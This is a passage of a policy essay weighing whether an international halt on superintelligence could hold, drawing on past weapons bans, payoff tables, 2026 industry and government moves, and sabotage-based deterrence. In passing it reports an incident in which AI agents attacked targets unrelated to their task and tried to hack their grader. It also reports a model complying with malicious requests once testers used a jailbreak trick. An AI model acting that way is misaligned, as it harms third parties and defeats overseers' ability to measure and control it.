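In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had just found the trial in a public register. Several scientists abroad had known something about his plans but had not reported him. Other researchers condemned the work, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such experiments a specific crime. Nobody has confirmed another case outside his project, though American start-ups began raising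 money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

No breach of the bans on human cloning has been confirmed, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later. But few people want a cloned child, and parents who fear passing on an inherited disease can usually have their embryos tested instead. Scientists also gain little from work they can't publish, and He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, was caught mainly because he wanted recognition. An AI developer, however, could profit from a secret model without telling anyone how it was trained.

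### Why some bans did better than others

The table compares the four bans with the proposed ban on superintelligence.

| Ban | What inspectors can look for | Reason to cheat | Alternative for those who comply | Effect of one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Uranium and reactors; hidden centrifuges only with luck | Very strong for a few states | A nuclear ally | One more nuclear power |
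| Biological | Very little | Moderate | Nuclear or ordinary weapons | A secret arsenal |
| Chemical | Stocks and factories | Weak | Ordinary weapons | A local attack |
| Edited babies | Almost nothing | Weak | Testing embryos | A few children |
| Superintelligence | Large groups of chips, for now | Possibly overwhelming | Today's AI | Possibly catastrophe everywhere |

Visible materials matter less to a ban's success than one might expect. Inspectors can barely detect gene editing, yet the ban on it has nearly held. The biological weapons convention failed because one powerful government badly wanted the weapons and nobody could check whether it was making them. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a ban seems able to survive either poor inspection or strong motives to cheat, though not both.

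Countries have found it easier to accept limits on weapons when they had alternatives. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, when the country already had thousands of nuclear ones. Allies such as Japan and West Germany could go without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them. The biggest powers have never agreed to give up their own nuclear weapons, for which they see no substitute. An AI halt would require the two leading countries to give up the most valuable thing either might build, which is closer to nuclear disarmament than to anything the Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved.

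Governments have also limited bans to what they could check. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground, where checking was hardest. Governments could similarly ban only the largest AI training runs, but smaller runs would then remain legal, as underground tests did.

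A ban's purpose determines how many breaches are acceptable. In more than fifty years, only one country has joined the nuclear treaty, cheated and built the bomb, and most people would call that a success. MIRI would call one such case a total failure. But the record looks much better if the goal is a ten-year delay rather than permanent prevention, because even determined governments took many years to get from stolen designs to a bomb.

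### Does software make AI different?

A sceptic can reply that none of this history applies, because people can copy software. Even with Khan's drawings, Pakistan still had to build thousands of high-precision centrifuges and keep them spinning, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model could start using it the same day. Every additional bomb also needs more uranium, while another copy of a model costs almost nothing. Daley therefore warns that inspectors provide "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

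The risk that a trained model will be stolen is a strong reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, and to check continuously during training. It is a weaker argument against attempting any halt, since a thief would still need a great many chips to make the copy do the work of a large research department.

Commercial value is the more serious difference. The nuclear treaty allows centrifuges despite the danger, because power stations need the fuel they make. Wood and colleagues calculate that a plant big enough to supply one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of bombs a year, and that its owner could begin the switch within days. The chemical convention bans substances with few peaceful uses and leaves companies free to sell nearly everything else, whereas a halt to advanced AI would ban the AI industry's next main product.

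Governments have banned profitable products before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that one of these chemicals was still being made, and traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell sharply. The ban worked because secret production could be detected in the atmosphere and because manufacturers had substitutes to sell. An AI company under a halt could keep much of its present income by selling its existing models, but it would have no substitute for the income that investors expect from better ones.

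## Would governments adopt a halt and keep to it?

A government deciding whether to accept a halt has to weigh what it could gain by racing against the danger, and guess what its rivals will do. It might be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on a few quantities, some of which can change.

### When holding back is the best choice

In a hypothetical case, two equally strong states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. The possible results have invented scores for each state: 100 for ending up level with its rival, 130 for ending up ahead, 50 for ending up behind, and 0 for a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. A catastrophe can happen only if at least one state races. The table gives the average score for a leader who thinks racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and for one who thinks the risk is 40%.

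| This state | Its rival | Leader who expects a 5% risk | Leader who expects a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 100 | 100 |
| Races | Holds back | 123.5 | 78 |
| Holds back | Races | 47.5 | 30 |
| Races | Races | 95 | 60 |

The less worried leader does better by racing whatever the rival does. If both leaders think this way, both race and get 95, although both would have preferred 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The more worried leader races only if the rival does, so mutual restraint is stable once both believe in it. With these scores, the change comes when

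(1 − risk) × 130 = 100

or at a risk of about 23%. A bigger prize needs more fear to offset it. If ending up ahead were worth 200, the risk would have to reach 50%.

Even a worried leader needs some trust. If c is the chance that the rival holds back, the leader who expects a 40% risk should hold back when

100c + 30(1 − c) > 78c + 60(1 − c)

which means when c is above 58%. At a risk of 60%, a 29% chance is enough.

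Verification raises c, because each side can see that the other has stopped. It also makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat early, the rival starts racing too, so the less worried leader gets 95 from cheating instead of 123.5. Cheating is then worse than complying once the chance of being caught exceeds about 82%. If being caught also brings sanctions that subtract 20 points, the threshold drops to 48%. A leader who expects a 20% risk would be deterred by only a 17% chance of detection, even without sanctions. Good inspections can therefore make up for a low level of worry, but a leader who sees no danger at all gets 100 from either mutual racing or mutual restraint, and so has no reason to sign an agreement.

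Real rivals are not equally strong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. A state that expects to finish second gains less from a race, so by this reasoning China should be easier to persuade to halt than the United States. That holds only if a halt would leave the two countries equal, and Chinese officials might well expect it to preserve the American lead.

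Second place could also be much worse than 50 points. Goldstein and Salib warn in Lawfare that it could mean annihilation if war broke out with an opponent whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance. They see this as a reason not to race, but a frightened government could see it as a reason to race harder.

### The record of 2026

Companies and governments made at least eight notable moves towards restraint in 2026, and only the last restricted any training.

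In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause. According to Fortune (2026), the pause would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to state what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that the offer was insincere, but a company that offers to stop if everyone else stops gives up nothing until somebody accepts. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, without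 setting conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the companies, and its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and Anthropic's, Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to use those tools yet.

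In September Amodei published a plan for slowing down. One of his two reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps: companies admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The other two could restrict training, but they depend on others who have not agreed to them.

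Later that month President Trump received President Xi in Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and officials who use it may learn to trust each other a little, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

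Four days after the White House announced the channel, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by their boards. The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The auditors could help a later government enforce limits, since they would already be on site.

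Two international appeals followed in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

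### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it needed to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

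Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the usual lead over China.

The delay does much less to postpone danger. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic has learned by then. In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research has a larger effect, of two to four weeks, if the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over the research. Both figures come from a model of events that nobody has seen, and I would not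 rely on the exact number of days. Still, the comparison suggests that a government would gain very little time by stopping the large runs while leaving research alone.

### Benefits, rivals and the law

Three objections to a halt would remain even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

One drawback of a halt is that people would miss the benefits of better AI. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If better medicine could prevent even a tenth of the world's 60 million annual deaths, a year's delay would mean that six million people die who might have lived. That would be a terrible loss, but six million is 0.075% of the people now alive, so on Carlsmith's way of counting, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage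 points.

Existing models would remain useful during a halt. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities froze at their June level, and cites Mythos Preview, which found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks with selected partners. It is much less certain that today's models could deliver the cures Amodei hopes for.

The value of a halt also depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are an almost endless source of insight. That supports a pause now, but during a halt of several decades, researchers would eventually learn what they could from today's models and might need the next ones to make progress.

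The second objection is that a less careful state would take the lead. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also thinks Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are fair criticisms, though they concern misuse more than loss of control, and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises.

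Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers rely partly on American work. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. Anthropic also says Chinese models are close behind partly because of large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. But Chinese companies could still copy existing American models. A domestic slowdown would therefore do more to stop China from overtaking the United States than from catching up, because once it had caught up it would have to continue with its own chips and ideas.

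There are few of those chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most significant factor the United States can control (Chhabra, 2025). Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls on that access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

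I find this convincing for a slowdown of some months. It can't justify a slowdown of many years, because the lead is not that long. Export controls also make the longer agreement harder to reach. Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead, and a weaker side does sometimes bargain more readily. But the weaker side may also conclude that the stronger side wants to keep it weak, and so concentrate on making its own chips.

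The third objection is antitrust law, which applies to companies rather than governments. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output automatically, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause has the form of such an agreement. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count. In a case about engineers who refused to compete on price, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition would endanger the public.

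Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause, and others would stop developing similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement would carry the most legal risk. Having each company sign a separate contract with a common auditor would be easier to defend. Binding promises, notifications and penalties for defectors make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

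A government could still impose a halt. Felstead notes that if Congress required companies to stop at a certain level of capability, the problem would largely disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### China's position

China's government has not publicly offered to halt frontier AI. Its formal position dates from October 2023, when it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. The initiative also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies or coercive measures to hold others back, an objection plainly aimed at American export controls. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international body for cooperation on AI.

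Xi kept to this position in Washington. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he took a more measured tone than Trump and said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account of what the two had agreed.

China controls domestic AI more closely than the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's rules, which include compulsory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. A government that already licenses models would need fewer new controls to stop some of them. But Beijing also promotes AI as economic policy, and its AI+ Initiative gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and government.

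So Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction that nobody has tested by making an offer. Neither Xi's remarks nor Trump's show that he puts the risk anywhere near the 23% at which restraint becomes stable in the example above, and Trump sounds further from it than Xi. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. That seems right for now, mainly because the Cold War leaders had seen what nuclear weapons do.

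### States that stay out

Even if the United States and China agreed to a halt, countries outside the agreement could weaken it. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, such a country could hire researchers who no longer have legal work at home, let members secretly move projects there, or sell AI services more cheaply because it ignores the rules. It could also keep improving chips and algorithms, although the team expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage.

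The main defence is the draft treaty's ban on selling AI chips to such countries. Members would also monitor their own data centres for foreign customers, since a developer without chips could otherwise rent them over the internet.

The ban on research would also apply to members' citizens abroad, and members would pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that rogue states would have to outbid members to hire them. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for permitted uses, and poorer members would get help with the cost of inspections. Countries that refused to join would face bans on imports of their AI services, and the draft's provisions for sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks would apply to them too.

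The plan looks strong enough to stop a small or medium-sized country, at least while dangerous training needs thousands of chips. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a country that breaks such norms, but North Korea endured the sanctions and kept its bomb. The plan is much weaker against a great power. The team acknowledges that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it. Other members with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and race too.

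### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to fear that the state would dominate them if it kept control of the system, and that everyone would be destroyed if it lost control. The rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try to build a superintelligence.

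The three think that this situation more or less exists already and that governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on an order of responses, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to know that a project is harmless.

In the payoff table, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. Deterrence could therefore restrain even a leader who doesn't fear AI, which a treaty based on shared fear cannot do.

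The comparison with nuclear weapons has drawn much criticism, including from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. To stop an AI project, a government would have to strike first, against buildings in another country, based on a guess about what the project was about to achieve. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine how fast the company's research was speeding up. A spy agency would find this harder to judge, and if it set its threshold for raising an alarm too low, it might start a war over an ordinary model.

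Sabotage might also fail. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and already cope with frequent breakdowns, so a cyberattack that only crashed the machines would delay the project by hours. To do more, the attacker would have to damage the model without anyone noticing, or destroy the chips. Spreading the training over many sites makes both harder. The threat of an attack would do little to deter a leader who expected it to delay the project by only a few weeks, and it would give the developers a reason to hurry and to hide their work.

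These objections are weakest when governments have already agreed on a limit and inspectors are watching the chips. A training run above the limit would then be a fairly clear signal to act, and a government could explain to the rest of the world why it had done so. MIRI's draft treaty uses the threat of force in this way. Without an agreement, rival governments would each decide for themselves which of the other's data centres had become intolerable.
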